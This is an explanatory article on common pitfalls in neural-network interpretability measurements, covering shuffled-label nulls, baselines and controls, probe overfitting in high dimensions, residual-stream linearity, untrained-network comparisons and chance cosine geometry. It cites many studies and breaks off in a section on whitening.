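# Common pitfalls in interpretability evaluations and the tests that detect them

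## What interpretability measurements claim and how they can mislead

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Developers choose how a network trains but do not write the procedures it learns, so finding those procedures requires examining the trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to the 1980s and describes a productive period between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued which linguistic properties they could identify from a model's internal numbers. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reconstruct the computation itself, grew out of several such lines of research.

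In most interpretability studies, a researcher records numbers from inside a network, computes a score from them, and interprets the score as showing, for example, that a layer contains the sentiment of the text or that a direction represents honesty. The arithmetic is usually correct, but errors arise in the interpretation because many standard scores come out high even when nothing of interest is present.

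### From text to prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector called an embedding for each one. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of coordinates in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The model consists of layers, and each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block (a small feed-forward network). *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, gives the two updates in a form close to this:

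x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention moves information between positions. In models that generate text from left to right, it can only bring information forward from earlier tokens. The MLP works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and every block's output so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one could rotate the residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behavior unchanged. Single coordinates therefore need not mean anything, so researchers look for directions instead. "Activation" will mean the vector that a network computes at one layer and one token position.

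Before each block, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size. Elhage and colleagues left this step out of their equations because most of it can be folded into the neighboring weights. The remaining part is a scale that varies with the input. It affects measurements because adding the same vector has much less effect when the residual stream vector is long than when it is short. After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A final function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

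### The main measurements

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. A researcher can split the network into parts and ask what each part does, or start with a human concept and search the network for something that corresponds to it.

The linear probe belongs to the concept-first approach. The researcher collects labeled inputs, records the activation h for each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for one class and low for the other. A common measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference-of-means method skips the fitting and gets a direction by subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other. Researchers use good scores on new inputs to support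 the claim that the model holds the information at that layer, and often the stronger claim that the direction is the model's representation of the concept.

Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Researchers typically cite a high value as evidence that the model treats two concepts as related, or that two procedures have found the same thing.

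A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each of the model's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. It doesn't need a list of concepts to start from. Each entry is a latent, often called a feature. Another language model then typically reads the passages on which a latent is active and writes an explanation ("mentions of taxes"), which is scored on how well it predicts the latent's activity on unseen text. The claim is that the dictionary lists concepts the model really has. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the training objective does not guarantee this, since many different sparse dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well.

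The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding directly to an activation from the middle of the model, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a ranking of vocabulary tokens, which researchers read as the model's provisional prediction. According to *MicroLens* (2026), researchers have used these readings as evidence that multilingual models pass through English before answering in another language.

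The remaining methods change the computation and observe the output. Patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, if copying an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" makes "Paris" much more likely, that activation carried something relevant. Ablation removes a component or a direction. Steering adds a direction to the activations to shift behavior a particular way. All three support claims about causes, which probes and lenses cannot do alone, but an intervention can also change behavior for the wrong reason.

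### Four claims that need separate evidence

A sentence such as "the model represents sentiment at layer 15" can assert four different things.

An interpretability measurement may show only that information can be decoded from a model's activations. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, refusal is decodable at a layer if the activations there predict whether the model will refuse a request. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

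A stronger reading is that the direction represents this concept and not another one that accompanies it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons activates whenever the model chooses the Spanish masculine article. Because "doctor" and "male" pick out the same people in that data, no amount of it can show which of the two the neuron tracks. The difference matters because a model that relies on "doctor" is inferring gender from profession, rather than just registering gender. Distinguishing the two requires sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors.

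The sentence may also mean that the model uses the information, so that removing it would change later computation. Showing this requires an intervention. Finally, the finding may not hold for other prompts or other models, though readers tend to assume it does. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) repeatedly trained small networks on one task from different random starting points and found that the networks varied considerably in which internal building blocks they used.

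Evidence for one of these claims can be strong while another fails. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by 1.875, against at most 0.486 for any other type of problem. A simple classifier could identify the type of task from the heads' outputs, and restoring the leading head's original activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, these heads had a role in time arithmetic. Quirke then copied the leading head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt to test whether it carried the operation. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But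 in a control where both prompts asked for subtraction, the log-probability of the donor prompt's answer rose by 1.338. The activation had carried the general context of its prompt rather than the operation. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, so heads that do carry an operation may exist elsewhere.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how readers interpret verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely and by convention, so it counts claims that could be misread, which aren't necessarily errors.

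### Nulls, baselines and controls

Suppose a researcher has 200 product reviews, half positive and half negative. The researcher computes a difference of means on 100 of them as a proposed sentiment direction, then measures its AUROC on the other 100. To interpret that AUROC, the researcher needs to know what it would have been if there were no sentiment direction.

The spread of values one would see in that case is the null. To estimate it, the researcher shuffles the labels "positive" and "negative" among the reviews and repeats the whole procedure, perhaps a thousand times. With 50 reviews of each kind in the test set, shuffled labels give values that center on 0.5 and mostly fall between 0.39 and 0.61, so a result of 0.58 is unremarkable. The shuffled runs have to copy everything the researcher did. If the researcher tried 32 layers and reported the best, the result should be compared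 with the best of 32 shuffled results, which would average about 0.62 if the layers were independent. Testing on the same reviews that produced the direction inflates the result even more, because with 4,096 coordinates of independent noise, a difference of means separates 200 randomly labeled examples almost perfectly.

Shuffling labels review by review can also mislead. If the 200 reviews came from only 20 authors, each consistently pleased or displeased, there are only 20 independent cases. The null distribution is then too narrow, which makes the result look more surprising than it is. The labels should be shuffled by author, so that all of an author's reviews still share one label.

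The null score can be above zero. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted human-made descriptions of words from a model's embeddings, a standard way to argue that the embeddings contain semantic knowledge. On a table of 535 concepts and 62 features, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.74. The correlation was still 0.30 for shuffled features, and 0.01 for random noise. Comparing 0.74 with zero therefore overstates the result, though the gap between 0.30 and 0.74 is wider than the paper's wording ("nearly the same scores") suggests. Their more damaging finding came from a different dataset, where replacing each concept's correct category with a random one only lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.23. Other researchers build a null by running the measurement on a network with random weights.

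A baseline measures how well a simpler method does. If counting words like "excellent" and "awful" scores 0.90 on the reviews and the direction scores 0.92, the direction may capture little more than a word count.

Controls test a measurement method on cases where the answer is known. A negative control is a case in which the effect should be absent. Suppose the sentiment direction scores 0.95, far above anything in the shuffled runs, but most of the positive reviews are about novels and most of the negative ones are about phone chargers. The researcher then applies the direction to catalog descriptions of novels and chargers that express no opinion, and it separates them with an AUROC of 0.93. The original finding was a false positive because the direction tracks the type of product. Shuffling could not have exposed this because it only rules out chance, and the correlation with product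 type is real. For steering, a useful negative control is a random vector of the same length. If it changes the model's tone as much as the proposed direction does, the effect has little to do with sentiment.

A false negative looks like a true null result. Suppose a script records the activation at the first token of each review. Attention only carries information forward, so that activation contains nothing from later in the review. The direction scores 0.51, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model does not represent sentiment. A positive control, a case where the effect is certainly present, would have caught the mistake. The researcher could append "I loved it" or "I hated it" to every review and rerun the script. A score still near 0.5 suggests a problem with the script rather than the model.

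Passing an easy positive control proves little about harder cases. A method that detects sentiment in "I loved it" may still miss irony. The transfer method in Quirke recovered internal states that earlier work had shown to be portable, but Quirke grants that this does not prove the method would detect whatever attention heads carry in the harder setting.

### What should count as evidence

Even careful, peer-reviewed studies of the same tiny network setup can reach contradictory conclusions. Chughtai and colleagues examined a network with one hidden layer that had learned to compose permutations of five objects. They concluded that it turns each permutation into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and reads off the answer, and they reported that deleting everything that counted as noise under their theory did not hurt performance. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu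 and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the setup and also used interventions, but to support a different algorithm, in which neurons sort permutations into families (for instance, all those that send object 1 to place 5) and rule out families that cannot contain the answer.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons combine. They also ran a missing negative control by repeating Stander's interventions on a network to which the family-sorting account could not apply. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so the interventions had been weak evidence for that account. For a stricter test, they turned each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network with less computation than trying every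 input. Across 100 networks, the family-sorting account gave no guarantee for any network, while their unified account guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for about half and gave no guarantee for the rest. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a failed guarantee does not refute an explanation, because the program may guarantee less accuracy than the explanation could support.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this episode as its main example in arguing for continuous public review of interpretability results, including replications and negative findings too small for a paper. Under its preliminary guidelines, researchers should run each method on null cases, test it on held-out data, report failures alongside successes, and back correlations with interventions. The paper warns against treating such a list as a certificate.

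Lee and colleagues argue more generally that an interpretability claim should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a specified test could show it to be wrong, reproducible if the same mechanism turns up across runs and under small changes, and predictive if it specifies what will happen in conditions nobody has yet examined. "This is the sentiment direction" meets none of these criteria as it stands. A version that could at least be falsified is "Subtracting this direction will make the model continue positive reviews of any product with more negative words, and a random direction of equal length will not." In their assessment, no common family of methods meets all three criteria. They rate probing as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive, and they rate sparse autoencoders as not reproducible. These ratings are their judgments, not experimental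 results.

Some researchers reject this requirement and take a pragmatic view, in which a method earns trust by succeeding at well-chosen practical tasks, whatever it reveals about mechanisms. Joshi and colleagues discuss this view as the main alternative to their own. They reply that success on a test task carries over only if the evidence rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail in real use. For some purposes the two views differ little. Someone who wants to filter angry reviews needs the direction to work on next month's reviews and may not care whether the model uses it. Someone who also says that the model "represents anger" is making the other claims too.

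## Linear relations that hold for trivial reasons

Much of the evidence in interpretability comes from fitting a linear map, either as a probe or between two layers or models. A close fit suggests that the network has organized some information in a simple way. But the fit can be close even if the network has learned nothing, either because the architecture copies its input forward or because the map has more adjustable weights than there are data points.

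### Copying through the residual connection

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a linear map predicts the activations after a layer from those before it. Let X hold the activations before the layer, one row per token, and let Y hold the activations after it. They subtracted the average from each column and divided each matrix by its overall norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The linearity score is then

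1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²,

where the minimum runs over all square matrices A. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that no linear map does better than predicting the average. Layers in the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM model families scored around 0.99, even though attention and MLP blocks are both nonlinear.

Much of the linear relation between a layer's input and output comes from the residual connection, which adds each block's output to the running stream. A layer that receives x returns x + u, where u is its update. If u is unrelated to x and r times as long, the squared length of the output is 1 + r² times that of x. A linear map that copies x misses only u, so the unexplained share is r²/(1 + r²), which is about 1% at r = 0.1 and 8% at r = 0.3. The layer would therefore score 0.99 or 0.92 even if its update were pure noise.

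Small relative updates are common in practice. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that in Llama 3.1 70B the update shrinks sharply relative to the stream around the middle of the network and grows again only in the last few layers. Relative updates are small partly because each block normalizes its input. At initialization, all blocks therefore produce outputs of about the same size, while the stream they add to keeps growing. If the embedding also has that size and the outputs are uncorrelated, the stream entering the 20th layer has 39 units of squared length (one from the embedding and two from each earlier layer), and the 20th layer adds two more. Copying the layer's input then leaves 2/41 of its output's squared length unexplained, so an untrained 20th layer would score at least 0.95. Consistent with this, Razzhigaev and colleagues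 observed that pretraining gradually lowers the average score.

The test is to subtract the residual part and refit. The researcher computes the update U = Y − X from the original activations, fits a linear map from X to U, and divides the remaining error by the size of U. The best map for U is the best map for Y minus the identity, so the absolute error stays the same, but it is now compared with the size of U instead of Y. For a layer that scores 0.99 before subtraction, if r = 0.1, the error is as large as the update and the new score is about 0. If r = 0.3, the linear map explains about 88% of the update, so the layer really is close to linear.

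Razzhigaev and colleagues ran this test and reported a significant drop, which they attributed partly to the small updates. Fine-tuning still raised the residual-free score for every model and task they tried, by between 0.004 and 0.382, which copying cannot explain. They also found that they could delete some of the most linear layers, or replace them with linear maps, without much loss in performance. This is evidence about what the layers contribute, but deleting a layer with a tiny update may change little whether or not the layer is linear. Small updates can still be important, and Csordás and colleagues found that the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B matter about as much as the early ones for predicting the current token.

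Copying between layers also affects probe results. If layer 13 mostly repeats layer 12, a probe that works on one will usually work on the other, so success at ten neighboring layers is closer to one finding than to ten.

### Fitting any labels in high dimension

A second weakness of the linearity score is that it fits and scores the map on the same tokens. When there are no more tokens than coordinates, the score is 1 for practically any X and Y. Classifiers have the same problem.

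A linear classifier on d coordinates has d + 1 unknowns, which are its d weights and a threshold. Requiring it to output each training example's label, exactly +1 or −1, gives one equation per example. With up to d + 1 examples, these equations have a solution whatever the labels are, provided that the points are in general position. Points in general position have no accidental alignments, such as three points on one line.

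Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many labelings remain separable beyond that point. Let C(N, D) be the number of ways in which a classifier with D adjustable weights, threshold included, can split N points. When a new point arrives, every existing split extends in at least one way, by putting the point on whichever side it falls. It extends in both ways if the boundary can pass exactly through the new point, and forcing it to do so uses up one weight. Hence C(N + 1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D − 1), which gives

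C(N, D) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose D−1)].

For four points in a plane (D = 3), a line can separate the two classes in 14 of the 16 possible labelings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labelings that fail give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair. All 2^N labelings are separable when N is at most D, and exactly half are when N = 2D.

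Many language models have activations with 4,096 coordinates, which gives D = 4,097. With 2,000 examples, a linear probe can therefore reach 100% training accuracy on any labels, including coin flips. Random labels are still almost certain to be separable at 7,800 examples, and the probability falls to one half at 8,194. Real activations sometimes violate the assumption of general position. For example, in a model that processes text from left to right, two prompts with the same opening words have identical activations at those words, and no classifier can give identical points different labels. Such cases are too rare to make training accuracy meaningful.

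Held-out examples help show whether a probe's accuracy is trivial, because a probe fitted to random labels learns nothing that carries over to new examples. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of vision-language models, uses probes to separate the activations of models that received an image from those of models in a "blind" condition, with accuracy of 0.99 or more. To test whether the probe could separate any two sets of activations, the study took 1,000 activations from the image condition, randomly labeled half of them 0 and half 1, and refitted the same probe. Held-out accuracy averaged between 0.478 and 0.486 in the three models, and no layer exceeded 0.53.

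The same check works for numerical targets. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses a probe to predict a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of a process that generates the text. The paper shuffles the beliefs among the training activations only, refits the probe, and evaluates it on test data with the true beliefs.

Held-out accuracy above chance shows that some regularity extends from the training examples to the test examples. Fitting the training data does not guarantee this. A new activation brings the total to 2,001 points, still below 4,097, so classifiers that fit all 2,000 training examples can assign it to either class. The fitting procedure selects one of these classifiers, usually one with small weights, and that classifier generalizes only if the data have suitable structure. But that structure may already be present in the raw input,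 or the test set may repeat items from the training set. As with the product reviews, shuffling the labels rules out only chance and would not detect either problem.

### Random labels that stay fixed for each word

A probe can score well on held-out text even when its labels are random, as long as each word always gets the same label. Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a test on this fact in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, using probes that predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word has.

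The control task gives each distinct word in the vocabulary one tag, drawn at random according to the overall frequency of the tags. "Love" might be labeled a preposition, and it would keep that label in every sentence of the training and test data. The same kind of probe is then trained on these labels. Since the labels have no linguistic content, the probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

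| Probe and activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first ELMo layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, first ELMo layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, second ELMo layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained recurrent layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The MLP probe, which had 1,000 hidden units, beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags but could also memorize arbitrary tags for most words. On a second task, identifying each word's grammatical parent, it scored 92.3% on real labels and 93.0% on random ones. Its extra flexibility also led it to mislabel many proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun", which the linear probe could not do.

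Limiting the probe's capacity reduces memorization. Hewitt and Liang found that much smaller hidden layers, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and less training data could each raise selectivity on the part-of-speech task with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular remedy at the time but did not reliably raise selectivity. Another option is to compress the activations before training the probe. One control in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) projects each activation onto 64 random directions. By Cover's count, a linear classifier on 64 coordinates has an even chance of fitting random labels for 130 examples, compared with 8,194 for the full 4,096 coordinates.

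Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the way to check that a representation "genuinely encodes" a property. They describe the control as assigning random labels to inputs, but leave out the most important detail, which is that each word must keep the same label. Otherwise, memorizing the labels would not help the probe on new text.

Even with that detail in place, selectivity is hard to interpret as an absolute number. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. In the real task, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task gives each word a single label, so the ideal solution is a lookup table with no learned weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the activations came from a random model, so the score depends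 on both the probe's capacity and how easily it can recover the word from the activations. A layer can therefore become more selective just because words are harder to identify from it. This makes comparing two probes on the same activations safer than comparing the same probe on two models.

In the table, a probe on ELMo's second layer predicts real part-of-speech tags with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for untrained layers. The probe on the trained layer did slightly better despite having less access to word identity, so Hewitt and Liang concluded that it must have relied on something the model had learned about parts of speech. The small difference in accuracy may therefore understate what training added.

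### Untrained networks and raw inputs

Information can be easier to decode from the activations of a randomly weighted network than from the raw input. Each unit applies a nonlinear function to a random mixture of the inputs, and with enough units, some weighted sum of their outputs approximates almost any smooth function of the inputs. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) uses this result to argue that a successful probe cannot distinguish a learned linear representation from one produced by a wide random network.

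To measure the effect, the researcher builds the same architecture with random weights, records its activations on the same inputs, and trains the same probe. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used linear probes to predict chemical properties from the activations of a network trained to propose candidate drug molecules, using 32,054 molecules. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. The untrained copy's scores were within 0.036 of the trained network's on every property, and slightly higher for molecular size and weight. Training therefore had almost no effect on how well the probes could decode these properties. The trained network still contains the information and may use it, but the probe scores are not evidence that it acquired chemical knowledge.

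Comparison with an untrained network can also support a claim of learning. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) trained two networks to predict the next state of their environment, and penalized one of them whenever a linear probe failed to recover certain variables, such as the player's vertical position. Even variables outside the penalty became easier to decode from the penalized network than from an untrained one, but they did not become easier to decode from the network trained without the penalty.

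Researchers need to decide which weights to randomize. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared BERT, a language model from 2018, with 100 copies that had random transformer blocks but kept the original trained embeddings. This isolates what the blocks contribute beyond the embeddings. On a spatial prediction task, the random blocks degraded the signal in the embeddings, but a linear probe on their last layer still explained about 38% of the variance. The trained blocks did better, and by the final layer the difference was about 25 times the spread among the random copies. This rules out chance, but it doesn't show that the improvement was large. Random copies of a wide network give very similar scores, so even a modest gain can be many times their spread.

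Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can also miss a useful representation that the trained network has developed. Training often discards information that a task does not need, while random weights may preserve it, so the untrained network can match or beat the trained one on accuracy, as with ELMo's second layer. Comparing the networks when the probe has only a few training examples, or on a new kind of input, can reveal a difference that ordinary accuracy does not show.

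A probe on the raw input measures how much of the score is achievable without a network. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* used counts of three- to five-character strings from the text, with more weight on distinctive strings. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used averages of static word embeddings, vectors that stay the same in every context, to predict where and when named things belong. These averages also predicted well on random held-out names. Language models did better, mostly by placing names in the right country or century, but no representation in the study generalized well to whole continents or historical periods held out of training. Random held-out names would not have revealed this failure, although a model could have an internal map of the world and still fail the harder test. The embedding baseline also ignores word order and probably understates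 what word associations alone can achieve, so the language models' advantage over it does not show that they have such a map. For tasks on single words, the corresponding baseline uses only the token's identity.

### Reasons to expect real linear structure

Copying and excess capacity may not be the only causes of linear structure in transformers. Several parts of the model read the residual stream through a matrix multiplication, including the unembedding and the part of an attention block that carries content from one position to another. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that any feature these parts read must lie in a subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent) that stays the same in every context. If a matrix is to extract "France" from both "I went to Paris" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower", the two activations must share something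 that the matrix responds to in the same way.

The proof takes a few lines. If a linear readout returns the feature as w·h, where h is the activation, then two contexts with the same readout can have activations that differ only in directions orthogonal to w. The theorem applies only to "communicable" features, which are defined partly by being recoverable with a linear readout, so it does not show how many of a model's concepts are linear. An MLP block can use information in nonlinear form, and Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not cover how attention selects positions.

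They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 with an MLP in place of its final linear layer. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. With some random initializations, the model arranged its embeddings in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. The low probe score would have been impossible with a standard linear output layer, because that layer would itself be a linear probe with 95% accuracy. This argument is therefore strongest for the answer a model is about to give, at the final layer, and weaker for intermediate steps.

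In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) also start from the output layer, proving that if two models produce identical output scores through linear final layers, then under some technical conditions their last activations differ only by an invertible linear map and possibly a constant shift. A sensible family of probes should work equally well under any such change. Linear probes do, and so do polynomial probes of any fixed degree. On a task that required comparing information from two tokens, a restricted degree-2 probe scored 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points higher than a linear one. The theorem makes linear probes a principled first choice, but a poor linear score does not show that the information is absent.

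"Linear" also covers more than single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it for arithmetic on days. The circle lies in a plane, so it is linear in the sense that Saurez and colleagues need. A linear probe can separate any one day from the other six, since a straight line can cut one point off a circle. But seven successful probes would suggest seven separate directions and would not reveal the circle.

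One way to distinguish real linear structure from a trivial fit is to choose the direction before looking at any labels. Saurez and colleagues took the activation for each country's name, subtracted the average over all the names, and used the results to classify sentences that described a country without naming it. This method has no fitted weights, so excess capacity cannot explain its accuracy. In LLaMA3-8B, the best attention head reached 83% on five countries (chance is 20%). They picked that head from 1,024, but the best of 1,024 independent guessers would reach only about 29% on the 195 sentences. In GPT-2 Small, which has the same kinds of linear readout, the best head reached 38%, so the architecture alone evidently does not produce strong alignment between names and descriptions.

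*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* suggests three other checks. The first reverses the probe by predicting the activations from the variables of interest, such as position and speed. This works well if the representation is mostly linear in those variables, but poorly in a wide random network, where much of the activation consists of nonlinear mixtures that a linear map cannot predict. The second tests whether the variables lie along the directions in which the activations vary most. The third fits the probe under one condition and tests it under another. The first two can miss a feature that the model uses if it accounts for little of the total variation. A linear probe can also fail on a linear representation when the network packs more features into an activation than the activation has coordinates, because the features then interfere with each other.

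### Maps flexible enough to align any network with any algorithm

Interventions that rely on a fitted map do not remove the problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a method in which a researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, then trains an invertible map that transforms activations so that a few coordinates should hold that variable. The researcher swaps those coordinates between two runs, maps the result back into the network and lets the network finish its computation. The score is the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap. Most studies restrict the map to rotations or similar linear changes of coordinates.

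Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible answer has some activation that leads to it. The map can then work like a lookup table, identifying the two inputs from the swapped coordinates and returning an activation that produces the required answer. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, it can be perfect even if the network does not implement that algorithm.

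Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible maps on models from Pythia, a family with published training checkpoints. Each prompt named two people and broke off just as one was giving something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. Flexible maps aligned the proposed algorithm perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size tested. They aligned it less accurately with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which cannot do the task. On a simpler task with a small network, the score with random weights exceeded 80%. In the 410-million-parameter model, by contrast, linear maps approached a perfect score only after full training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues lean toward reading this as support for linear representations but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Their linear maps also sometimes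 scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

When the training and test sentences used different names, the flexible maps failed. Control tasks reveal the same weakness in probes, and the remedy is similar. The test set should contain words that the map has never seen. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even rotations can fit spurious features, so restricting the map to linear functions is not a complete safeguard. Its motivating example is a network that handles gender agreement between words and has one additional neuron, which an alignment map can use even though it plays no causal role in the model.

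## Geometric patterns that high dimension produces by itself

Two vectors can appear to have a meaningful relationship even when no map has been fitted between them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two independently chosen directions are close to perpendicular. This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of a quantity that depends on many independent coordinates to stay close to its average.

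### The cosine of two random directions

The cosine between two independent random unit vectors in d dimensions, each equally likely to point in any direction, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. That standard deviation is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.036 in 768 and 0.016 in 4,096. Rotating both vectors together does not change their cosine, so we can assume the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. Its mean is 0 because positive and negative values are equally likely. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The standard deviation is the square root of that average.

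Large values are very rare. *Modern GLOM* (2026) gives the bound

P(|cosine| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/4) + exp(−d/16).

In 4,096 dimensions, the probability of a cosine beyond ±0.1 is therefore below 1 in 10,000.

Suppose a researcher finds that a model's honesty and politeness directions have a cosine of 0.01 and concludes that the model keeps the two concepts separate. In 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs of directions have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031, so the result is weak evidence for that conclusion. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) describes orthogonality as the default in such spaces. A cosine of 0.2 would be almost 13 standard deviations from zero and would need an explanation other than chance, though that explanation may have nothing to do with honesty or politeness.

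### Orthogonal hierarchies and simplices

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argued that the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is orthogonal to the animal vector. They studied the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 coordinates per vector. They reasoned that adding a vector that represents "animal" to the model's final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal word against a bird word. Those odds depend on dot products with the unembedding vectors, so every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector. Under their definitions, this equality implies the orthogonality.

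They tested this on 957 noun and verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. First they whitened the unembedding vectors, which means subtracting the average and multiplying by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y. After whitening, the vocabulary as a whole varies equally in every direction. For each category, they then looked for a direction on which its words had large and similar projections. As predicted, the cosine between "child minus parent" and "parent" was close to 0. The 2024 abstract also stated that "simple categorical concepts are represented as simplices". A simplex is a triangle for three corners, a tetrahedron for four, and the higher-dimensional equivalent for more. The paper won a best paper award at a 2024 workshop and an oral presentation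 at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference.

ICLR's 2025 blog track also published a rebuttal, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues. They ran the original code on emotions, including opposites such as joy and sadness, and on five nonsense categories, each a list of around a hundred unrelated words. Neither set should show these patterns. In the plots, joy words sat near zero on the sadness axis, and the nonsense categories looked as orthogonal as the animal ones and also formed simplices. Both patterns also appeared for animal categories when random vectors replaced the model's unembeddings. The rebuttal concluded that the original results were "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

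The criticism is correct for the bare claim that the categories form a simplex. Three random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie on one line, and four almost never lie in one plane, so a handful of categories will form a simplex whatever they contain. If their vectors are independent and equally long, the simplex is also nearly regular, because every pair of corners is about √2 vector lengths apart. The size of the simplex may be more informative. A reader commenting on the critics' earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reported that random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also formed simplices, but with corners closer to the center than those of the animal categories.

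### What whitening guarantees

Golechha and colleagues traced the orthogonality to the whitening step. Let X be the k × n matrix whose rows are the centered unembedding vectors of k tokens in n dimensions, with singular value decomposition X = U S Vᵀ. Here U and V have orthonormal columns, and the diagonal matrix S records how much the tokens vary along each axis. The covariance is V S² Vᵀ/k, so whitening turns X into √k U Vᵀ. The dot products between whitened tokens are the entries of k U Uᵀ, which does not contain S.

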